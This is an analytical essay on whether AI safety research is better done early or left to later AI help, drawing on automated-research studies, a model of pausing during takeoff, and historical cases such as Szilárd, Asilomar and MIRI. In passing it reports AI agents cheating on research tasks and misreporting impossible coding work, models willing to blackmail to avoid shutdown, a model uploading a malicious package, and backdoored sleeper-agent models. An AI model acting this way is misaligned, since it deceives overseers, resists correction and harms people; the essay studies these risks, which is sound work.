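In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. This would bring many dangers besides AI takeover, including new weapons and dictators who use AI to stay in power. A sceptic might say that only alignment needs attention now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them for us.

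MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the sceptic about some problems, such as drug discovery. If AI is about to make the search for drugs much faster, paying for a bigger manual search today makes a difference only until that AI arrives, because its discoveries will then far outnumber the early ones.

They would prepare early if any of these conditions holds:

- The problem arrives before an AI that can deal with it.
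- The opportunity to act will close before then.
- Early work can change when people get help from superintelligence, who gets it, or what kind of help it is.

A seizure of power meets the first condition. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and any superintelligence that came later would belong to that group.

International agreements often meet the second condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last major one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

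Institutions can also be slow even when the science is fast. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US regulators met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason was a rule that they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even if a superintelligence could design a better vaccine in an hour, rules like this could still delay its approval.

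MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology and methods of reshaping human preferences until later, because they expect both to come late in the period of rapid progress. But they want a few people to develop expertise in these areas now. They argue that waiting for clear signs of danger would be too late, like buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door, and that little would be lost on much of the preparation if the rapid progress never comes.

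People cannot rely on an aligned superintelligence to align the first superintelligence, but they might leave that work to a weaker AI that is good enough to do alignment research and not strong enough to take over. The case for waiting therefore depends on how soon such an AI will exist and whether people will be able to trust its work.

### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, September 2026). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

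A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured automation in its own work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude was in effect rating its own contribution, which is a good reason to want outside checks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

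Claude's share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, as METR thought possible, the shared tasks would have to take much less time as well. Because the estimate covers AI research as a whole, it doesn't show how much of the safety research Claude leads.

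Chen and colleagues directly tested whether AI agents could do safety research. They gave the agents ten known faults of language models to fix, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and revealing private information. For each fault, a team of five agents proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents could see and build on each other's results for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the winning method also improved the model's score on a test the researchers had hidden from the agents.

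For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human one for all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favored the agents, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so the agents seem to have lost little by working without human ideas.

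People mattered more in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring AI. The best results came from agents working with human researchers, who were especially important for ideas. The agents were also not good enough at finding hacks, where a system games its score instead of doing the task.

These findings are fairly consistent. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers could already measure. An agent with a good benchmark can try 150 methods and keep the best, but somebody has to build the benchmark first. A person who spends 2027 looking for a slightly better way to stop a small model from flattering its users is in much the same position as the person searching for drugs by hand. But finding a way to measure a fault that nobody can measure yet may give AI agents something to work on.

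Early human work also helped the agents succeed. Before they proposed anything, other agents surveyed the existing literature for them, much of it written by people. If those people had waited for automated researchers, the agents would have had less to start from.

### Work that people can't check

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers were able to exclude these runs because they had rules and a way to check the code, but much of alignment research has no such check.

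In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI doing the research is not trying to deceive them. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next and decide whether it is safe to use. As the systems improve, people hand over more of the research.

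The difficulty comes from what Bowkis and colleagues call "fuzzy" tasks. Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct, but they may disagree about what an experiment implies, and sometimes all of them are wrong. Alignment research has more of these tasks than capability research because researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do enormous harm and see what happens. They have to test something safer and then judge how far the result applies to the real case.

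Scientists in other fields have been able to correct bad judgments because later results exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory counted against it. If people wrongly decide that a superintelligence is safe, they may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

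Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook. Some may be errors that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a secret test of another model in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test to that model. Current models already misreport their work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

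Many studies can also give false confidence if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous goal. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a one in twenty chance of being false, and every study would miss the goal if it were false, the chance is at least one in twenty. Thousands of studies by copies of the same AI might share many such assumptions.

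Errors could also accumulate from one generation to the next. If each judgment that the next system is safe has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. In a 2026 report described by The Decoder, Anthropic raises a similar worry about AI that builds its own successors at a pace limited only by computing power. The company is least certain whether people could solve alignment in that case, because rare faults might become more frequent and less understood until people lost control.

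Someone who favours waiting can answer that AI should do the checkable work and leave the difficult judgments to people. That would help a great deal, but the human part would then limit how quickly alignment could be finished. Suppose alignment takes 50,000 researcher-years, and AI can do nine-tenths of it almost instantly. The other 5,000 would keep the 600 or so technical safety researchers of 2025 busy for more than eight years. Early work on the part AI can do would be nearly worthless, but early work on the rest could decide whether people finish in time.

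### Whether safety research keeps up

Bowkis and colleagues' account supports MIRI's 2015 warning that AI might take over capability research first. A capability researcher can train a model, check its score, change something and try again, and an AI can run that cycle by itself.

Cotton-Barratt has since described how this affects the "safety tax", his term for the investment people need to make in safety at each level of AI ability. With most technologies, progress doesn't help people do the safety work. A better solar panel, for example, can't do research or negotiate a treaty. AI might do both, so its effect on the world at one stage can change how hard it is to stay safe at the next.

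He expects the tax to be low when AI is about as capable as people. Such a system would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity, and a company could watch for attempts to steer its research. He also expects the tax to be fairly low for very strong superintelligence, because by then people and AI will have worked out much of the general theory for aligning such minds. The most dangerous period would fall in between, when AI is mildly or moderately superhuman.

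In that middle period, AI might greatly speed up some fields while barely helping others. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely than safety research to get the larger speedup, because it is easier to score and probably requires less philosophical judgment about which directions are safe.

Suppose that staying safe requires as much safety research as capability research, so half of all research spending has to go to safety, but competition between companies allows only a fifth. If AI makes safety research five times as productive and does nothing for capability research, the required share falls to a sixth, which is within that limit. If AI makes both five times as productive, the required share is still half.

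Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and the shape of the tax is his own judgment. If strong superintelligence turns out to be harder to align than he expects, the tax might never fall. His account still makes the plan to wait for AI help more precise. The plan works only if AI becomes good at safety research before the tax gets too high for developers to bear. He wants more work on the middle period, including political groundwork for an agreement by all developers to accept a high tax. He doesn't want people to neglect the weaker systems that come first, because they bring the first appreciable risk and nobody can deal with it afterwards.

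### The last months before dangerous AI

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses “endgame safety” to mean safety work that people do just before, or even after, somebody has AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work has to happen then, because nobody can test the code for such a machine before it is written, and researchers will learn things from the nearly finished system that they could not have known earlier.

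Byrnes thinks people overlook how bad the working conditions will be in that final period when they conclude that a dollar or a researcher would do more good then than now. Researchers will be short of time, because if they hold their system back, a less careful developer may release one. They will also face the usual problems of a late start, such as steps that nobody can speed up and designs that are hard to change.

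Automated researchers would remove some of these difficulties. Byrnes points out that nobody can hire a huge number of good researchers at short notice, because later recruits will be less able or need training. But a company with enough chips can copy a trained AI researcher as often as it likes. Byrnes also lists writing the software for a safety programme as a slow job, and AI can do much of that.

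It is less clear that AI could speed up agreement among people. Byrnes gives evolution and plate tectonics as examples of theories that gained acceptance gradually, partly because stubborn opponents died and younger scientists replaced them. Researchers in the last months might find a good reason to stop and still fail to persuade the head of their own company or a rival one. An AI that argued the case well might make some people more suspicious.

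Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee a fix. Byrnes imagines researchers who have an early version of the dangerous AI and can make it deceive people on demand. They might not know how to stop it. Their fix might only make the AI better at not getting caught. Or they might discover that the whole approach was wrong and that they need to start over but don't have time.

One commenter gave a reason to want the final period sooner. If three companies have the most powerful models and one of them cares mainly about safety, perhaps a third of all automated research will go to safety. Two years later, eight companies may have such models, and the share may be only an eighth. The worry is reasonable, but the figures hold only if every company does the same amount of research and the safety-focused one devotes all of its research to safety. Byrnes objects to hurrying in general. He compares bringing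 the final period forward by some years to having every safety researcher hibernate for that long, when they could have worked through those years and the final period too.

His objection is strongest if researchers have useful things to do in the meantime. Another commenter, who agreed with him, thought that alignment research would eventually have stalled if AI had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years. People need some progress in AI to see what they are dealing with. The question is when research does the most good, given that people can learn more from later models but those models are also more dangerous.

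### Safety knowledge that accumulates

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of this choice in November 2026. It covers takeoff, which he defines as the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it far outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. In the model, a company divides its computing power during takeoff between serving customers, capability research and safety research.

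Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects people from every later model. The danger in any month is:

(danger from running the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

Each time *S* rises by about 0.69, all later danger halves. The danger from running a model grows with the time people spend with it, so it keeps growing during a pause. The danger from advancing depends on how far AI advances, so a pause stops it from growing.

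In Gan's main scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Developers can pause once, for 12 months, before a rival catches up. During the pause they stop capability research and use its computing power for safety research. Afterwards they take the same steps they would have taken without the pause, but a year later.

The best time to begin this pause is month 0, the start of takeoff, when it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Without the pause, the monthly dangers add up to 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance because 1 − e^(−1.39) is 0.75. Twelve months of intensive safety research remove about 89% of this danger, leaving 0.15. Waiting with the first, fairly safe model adds 0.01, so the new total is 0.16, or a 15% chance of catastrophe.

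A later pause would protect less of the development process, and people would spend the pause with a more dangerous model. About three-quarters of the danger in the scenario comes in the last three months, so a developer can't wait until the danger is obvious before pausing.

Gan then changed two assumptions that might favour waiting. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, and knowledge from weak models could lose its value as AI changes:

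| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Higher productivity alone isn't enough, because a year of research at the start already removes most of the later danger and leaves little for a more productive year to remove. With fading alone, the best date moves by two months, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. With both changes, waiting nine months lowers the risk by only three percentage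 points compared with starting at once.

The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the year of available delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that his model would also match the group's guess that strict risk limits could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. To do this, he assumed the limits were equivalent to a 12-month pause. He also notes that other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

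The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive, and the risk at full speed were still 75%, the same calculation suggests the pause would leave a risk of about 37%. If the research achieved nothing, a pause with no other benefit would only give a dangerous model more time to do harm.

Gan's model is about pausing during takeoff, so "early" means something different there than it did for Alexander in 2015. The model also starts the stock of knowledge, *S*, at zero, as if nobody had done any useful research beforehand. Under the model's formula, if researchers had raised *S* by 0.69 before takeoff and none of that knowledge faded, the risk at full speed would be 50% instead of 75%. In the scenario, a company doing its usual amount of safety research takes about eight months to learn that much.

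How much earlier knowledge would carry over is very uncertain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks researchers had little to learn from the models of a few years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving. He compares research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Gan takes this to mean that safety research is now far more productive than it was.

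Amodei's company sells these models, and his argument makes the years it spent building them look worthwhile, but he is probably right about much technical work. Nobody could have studied how an AI agent breaks out of a restricted environment before agents could do it. His comparison fits abstract work less well, since work on wireheading, Alexander's example, needed no model.

Amodei's argument is a reason to have waited until now for some experiments, but he wants to slow capability research so that people can learn from present models rather than wait for next year's. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. This agrees with Gan's result that more productive research later doesn't by itself justify waiting, especially as later models are also more dangerous to run.

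A year or two may not be long enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't expect people to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI speeding up the research. His group supplied the figures in Gan's scenario, where a year's pause at the best possible time still leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe.

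## What past cases of early work show

Alexander's commenters imagined Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945 and coming up with a locked box for punch cards. Other people were working on protecting information at that time, so we can check how well their work has lasted.

In September 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon finished a classified report on the theory of secret codes. He proved that nobody can break a code, however fast their machines, if its key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. The proof still holds. In 1936 Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine whether every other program will ever stop. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can detect every possible computer virus.

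This fits Alexander's distinction between finding out what kind of problem people face and writing instructions for a particular machine. Advice about punch cards was useless once people stopped using them, but Shannon's proof didn't depend on any machine. Alexander hoped that research on wireheading wouldn't either. He also recalled, though he couldn't find the source, a program that was supposed to evolve better code but instead changed the function that scored it.

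But neither theorem prevented hacking, because most intruders exploit careless programming or deceive people. More specific warnings didn't prevent it either. A 1972 study for the US Air Force described how an attacker could take over a computer by sending a program more data than it had set aside room for. Programmers didn't act on the warning, and sixteen years later the first major internet worm spread partly by exploiting this flaw.

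### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

In 2015 MIRI published two case studies by its researcher Katja Grace, who wanted to know whether anyone had successfully prepared for a danger like advanced AI. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists the features that make such preparation look unpromising: the danger is new, few eminent scientists are worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedy has no other use, there is little feedback, and the work starts at least fifteen years ahead.

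Her other study is about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who realised in 1933 that if one nuclear reaction released neutrons that set off more than one further reaction, the process could grow into an enormous explosion. He patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the study, it is unclear whether he wanted to keep the idea secret or bring it to the military's attention, and the patent achieved neither.

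Szilárd's early start gained him very little time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains that the missing piece was fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which a German chemist discovered in December 1938. By then Szilárd had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years, and only one other person is known to have had the idea. But once news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week. Szilárd had planned to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

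Szilárd later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. He tried several:

| What Szilárd did | Years before the bomb | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patented the chain reaction (1934) | 11 | No clear effect |
| Asked Joliot-Curie not to publish (1939) | 6 | Joliot-Curie refused, and Germany soon began a secret project |
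| Helped to warn President Roosevelt (1939) | 6 | A government committee achieved little for about three years |
| Persuaded Fermi to withhold measurements of graphite (1940) | 5 | Germany probably relied on scarce heavy water as a result |
| Persuaded Louis Turner to delay a paper on making plutonium (1940) | 5 | Other countries may have learned of this route later |

The precautions that may have worked came after the discovery of fission, when Szilárd could tell which results would help build a bomb. Their effect is uncertain. Ord points out that Soviet scientists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. MIRI concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

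The warnings may also have done harm. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason scientists joined the American and British projects. Albert Einstein, who signed the letter to Roosevelt, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Ord thinks the atomic scientists foresaw the main issues well and had some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall.

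Like the early AI safety researchers, Szilárd was far ahead of his colleagues in recognizing a new and complicated danger. But he was mainly trying to control who got a weapon, while most AI safety research is meant to make a machine safe no matter who builds it. His case is therefore better evidence about secrecy and political warnings than about technical work.

### What a late crash programme could do

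The bomb project also started late and succeeded, and it is one of the best examples for the view that a rich country can make up for lost time. The United States spent about $15 million on it up to late 1942, then more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. At its peak the project employed over 125,000 people. It pursued two kinds of bomb that needed very different methods, and finished the first of each within three days of each other.

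Most of that money went to building and running factories, though. Ord estimates that scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the cost, and the project was better at funding ideas than at finding them. For two years the Americans didn't realize that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, until they learned it from the British.

Separating the useful kind of uranium from the rest took about 60% of the budget, and the wartime teams also gave up on using centrifuges to do it. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques, and these machines proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly. A few engineers with more time might have found the better one.

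A crash programme could therefore do well on alignment if most of the work is like building factories, and AI systems could supply much of that labour. It would do worse if success depends on someone questioning a design that everyone else has accepted. The atomic bomb was also an easier goal in one respect, because its builders could explode one in the desert to see whether it worked.

### "Don't worry" in 1940

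In 1940, while Szilárd was trying to keep results secret, *Scientific American* published a one-page article by J. Harrington to reassure readers who worried that uranium experiments might blow up New York. Anders Sandberg, who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, discusses the article in *Don't Worry*, a blog post that borrows its title.

The reassurance came from an experiment in which French physicists started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water. The reaction died out because the neutrons were too fast to split enough further atoms. The physicists warned that this result might hold only under the conditions of their experiment, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general. Less than three years later, Fermi's team produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

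Sandberg explains that engineers can change the conditions. They can slow the neutrons, which makes a reactor possible, or use a kind of uranium that fast neutrons split easily, which makes a bomb possible. He sees the same mistake in the argument that AI will stay safe because today's systems are unreliable. They may be unreliable now, but developers are working hard to change that.

The article was also misleading because it lacked the most worrying result. That spring, two physicists in Britain had worked out that a bomb might need surprisingly little uranium, but they told the government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing, so a magazine could not report it. AI companies also keep many test results private, so outsiders could be misled in the same way today.

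The 1940 article's bad forecast can't show that reassurance is usually wrong. People remember the article because atomic bombs were used in 1945. In 2008, physicists assured the public that a new particle accelerator near Geneva would not create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and they were right.

### The Asilomar conference

Grace's second case is the one people most often cite as a model for AI. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but Berg decided not to after another scientist raised concerns. The following year, a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms.

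In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and everybody complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the halt and drew up safety rules for different levels of risk. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

The dangers that prompted the Asilomar conference turned out to be close to non-existent, so it shows the downsides of precaution in an easy case. Researchers postponed some promising experiments for about seven months, then worked under strict rules that gradually loosened. As a useful side effect, the conference forced some scientists to learn how to handle microbes properly. Fast progress had attracted people without this training, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*,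 published in 2025, credits the conference with shaping the biosafety levels that laboratories use to classify these risks.

It is much less clear whether the rules would have prevented a real catastrophe. They relied partly on weakened bacteria that were thought to be unable to live outside the laboratory but proved hardier than expected. Grace imagines that a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and that safety rules halve the chance. The rules would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape destroyed civilisation, they would delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

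The scientists might also have found it hard to stop permanently. Grace notes that many wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation, and that some opposed any restriction on science on principle. They did ban a few especially dangerous experiments, but giving up the whole field would have been a far greater sacrifice.

Asilomar and AI safety both involve a new danger, a complicated prediction and potentially disastrous mistakes. Asilomar had far more support from leading scientists, since three of its five organisers went on to win Nobel Prizes. The biggest difference is that Asilomar dealt mainly with immediate dangers. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that people spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they had enough to do with the experiments that were already possible.

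The conference is therefore evidence that scientists can act promptly when a danger is close, which supports waiting more than starting decades ahead. The comparison fits AI better in 2026 than it did in 2015 because the systems now exist. But the people at Asilomar were mostly academics who depended on public grants, and it is much harder to get rival companies to halt work on a product that already earns them billions.

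### The search for better examples

For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the research group AI Impacts later looked for other people who had acted well ahead of a danger. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of ten on features similar to Grace's, with nearly half of the weight on how many years ahead people had acted. Szilárd scored 7.24 and Asilomar 5.70, and none of the new cases scored higher than Szilárd.

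Antibiotic resistance came closest, with a score of 7.11. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin might make microbes resistant to it. AI Impacts dated the first documented cases to more than 20 years after the warning, but doctors had reported penicillin-resistant bacteria in hospital patients by 1942. Fleming was describing a problem that already existed, so the case is much weaker than its score suggests.

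A better example is the work on codes that a quantum computer could not break, which scored 6.80. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed exactly how a large quantum computer would defeat the most common codes. Cryptographers could therefore design replacements, and try to break one another's designs, without such a machine. The US standards agency published the first approved replacements in 2024, when nobody had yet built a quantum computer large enough to break the old codes. But this early work depended on a precise description of the threat, which AI safety researchers have never had.

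By contrast, AI Impacts judged that the year 2000 problem, in which old software stored years as two digits, would have been easy to deal with even if people had started shortly before the deadline.

AI Impacts noticed that people in these cases usually had more feedback than AI safety researchers seemed likely to get. Even Switzerland, preparing for an invasion that never came, could learn from other countries' wars. Either feedback is more common than people expect, or AI offers unusually little. Since 2020, the first explanation has held up well for existing AI systems, which researchers can test and retrain. But it doesn't help with a system whose first serious failure would leave no chance to correct it.

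### MIRI's mathematical programme

AI safety research is now old enough to have its own record of early work. From 2013, MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of reliable reasoning and decision-making. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that people could already make progress on foundational research that would make aligned systems easier to build. The largest part of the agenda was about how to design an agent that keeps pursuing its goals as intended, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this work on agent design one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

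Outsiders already doubted MIRI's work in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, arranged reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best recent work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) reports a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Despite "strong reservations", Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had recognised the alignment problem so early. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years.

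Those 20 years end in 2036. In late 2023, MIRI's own researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, which would be 2032. Deep learning is still the dominant method, so if that forecast is right, AGI would probably arrive under the conditions in which the reviewers expected the work to be of little use.

A commenter in the discussion *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* argued that MIRI's research could be worthwhile even if MIRI was wrong about the future, because its assumptions were unusual and research can be valuable when it covers possibilities that nobody else is exploring. The programme was cheap enough to be a reasonable bet. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or less than $40 million in total, under 2% of the cost of the $2 billion programme in the earlier example.

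One of the best-known results of this early work is about switching a machine off. As Burden and colleagues explain, Nate Soares and others showed that no simple score for being shut down gives good behaviour. Suppose a system earns 10 points for doing a task the careful way. If shutdown earns less, the system scores higher by keeping people away from the off button, and if shutdown earns more, it scores higher by making them press it.

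Setting the score at exactly 10 doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards gambling. A reckless method with an even chance of earning 18 points or nothing averages 9, which is worse than being careful. But if the system can get itself shut down whenever the gamble fails, it earns either 18 or 10, for an average of 14, which is better than being careful.

Ten years later, in the tests that worried Jan Leike, most models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. MIRI had identified an important problem long before anyone could test for it, but its early work was less useful for solving it. Today's language models don't work from an explicit list of scores, and some extra training data, rather than a theorem, stopped the blackmail.

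### MIRI changes its mind

MIRI judges its research more harshly than most outsiders do. In 2017 it shifted towards new projects that involved much more engineering. In 2020, Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

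MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Two months later, MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that after two decades of study it thought the field was "nowhere near" being able to give a superintelligence a lasting concern for worthwhile goals. MIRI had no obvious reason to belittle its own research, although a pessimistic view of alignment supports its present campaign for a halt.

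Slow progress alone doesn't show whether MIRI started too early or too late, because either could explain a decade with few results. If alignment requires a long series of steps, people should have started sooner and in greater numbers. But if researchers needed to see modern AI first, much of the work was premature.

A commenter on the strategy update thought MIRI was giving up too soon. By the commenter's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and many of them shared basic assumptions. A field can look stuck until somebody finds the right concepts. Physicists spent decades looking for the aether before Einstein made it unnecessary.

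In the earlier example based on Cotton-Barratt's model, 20 people working for ten years would do 200 researcher-years of work. If the problem's difficulty were anywhere between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the chance that this would be enough is only 26%. Failure would be the most likely result from the start, so it would be weak evidence that a larger field would fail too.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

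Another strand of early research stayed closer to existing machines. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five ways in which a machine that learns might cause accidents. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to (side effects).
- It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking).
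- Its owner might be too busy to check all its work (scalable oversight).
- It might put a wet mop in an electric socket while trying something new (unsafe exploration).
- What it had learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (a change of conditions).

The problems on the list are still relevant. Models that cheat on programming tests are hacking their reward, and scalable oversight is still the problem that worries Leike and Hubinger most. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package while pursuing a fictional target, and fifteen systems installed it, which is a much more serious side effect than the standard example of a robot breaking a vase.

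Many of the methods that came next have had less influence. Researchers tested penalties for side effects in small grid-based game worlds. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic instead tested exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. RLHF, which Christiano, Amodei and others applied to modern AI in 2017, is the main exception, though it also helped make chatbots commercially useful.

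Later researchers would surely have noticed some of these problems without the paper, because a model that cheats on its tests is a problem for the company trying to sell it. The paper probably did more by giving ordinary machine-learning researchers specific problems to work on, at a time when many of them associated AI safety with science fiction.

Some researchers doubt that early technical work achieved much. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant estimated that most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. The participant thought it fairly likely that people would look back and say really good safety work began only once there were systems in which to study the risks. Amodei later made a similar point when he compared old models to bacteria, though he had helped write the best-known paper of the earlier period.

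If they are right about the factor of ten, the expected return in the $2 billion example falls from 150 times the cost to 15 times. Extra early work would still be worth paying for, but a funder with a fixed budget would have done much better to wait.

### Early training and institutions

Training people has had a clearer effect than most of the early papers. In 2015, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute ran a round of research grants funded by a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* says Open Philanthropy staff reviewed the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers. They found that the $6 million available would not cover all the promising proposals, so they planned to add money. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

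MIRI also trained people. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, says a later two-year grant of about $2.65 million would support activities including a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Some of the people around MIRI later influenced the wider field. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and three others described how training might give a system a different goal from the one its developers were rewarding. Such a system might behave well only until training ended.

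No AI system in 2019 was known to do this. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of the idea on language models. They trained models to misbehave when a particular signal appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. This is one of the better examples of theory that later researchers used, and the gap was only five years.

The current shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers is perhaps the strongest evidence for an early start. Extra funding can't give a newcomer ten years' experience in two. If twice as many people had entered the field in 2015, some of them would be supervising others today, even if every paper they had written since was obsolete.

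The same early efforts also helped produce the founders of Anthropic, which critics count among the causes of the AI race. It is hard to credit those efforts with the company's safety research without also holding them partly responsible for its models.

### What nobody can observe

When a precaution succeeds, no disaster occurs, so its benefit is hard to see in any one case. Suppose a danger causes a catastrophe one time in ten without early work and one time in twenty with it. A good outcome is then 90% likely without early work and 95% likely with it, so a single good outcome is almost no evidence that the work helped. It would take about 43 such cases, all ending well, to raise the odds that early work helps tenfold. Grace had two cases, and in one of them the danger was not real.

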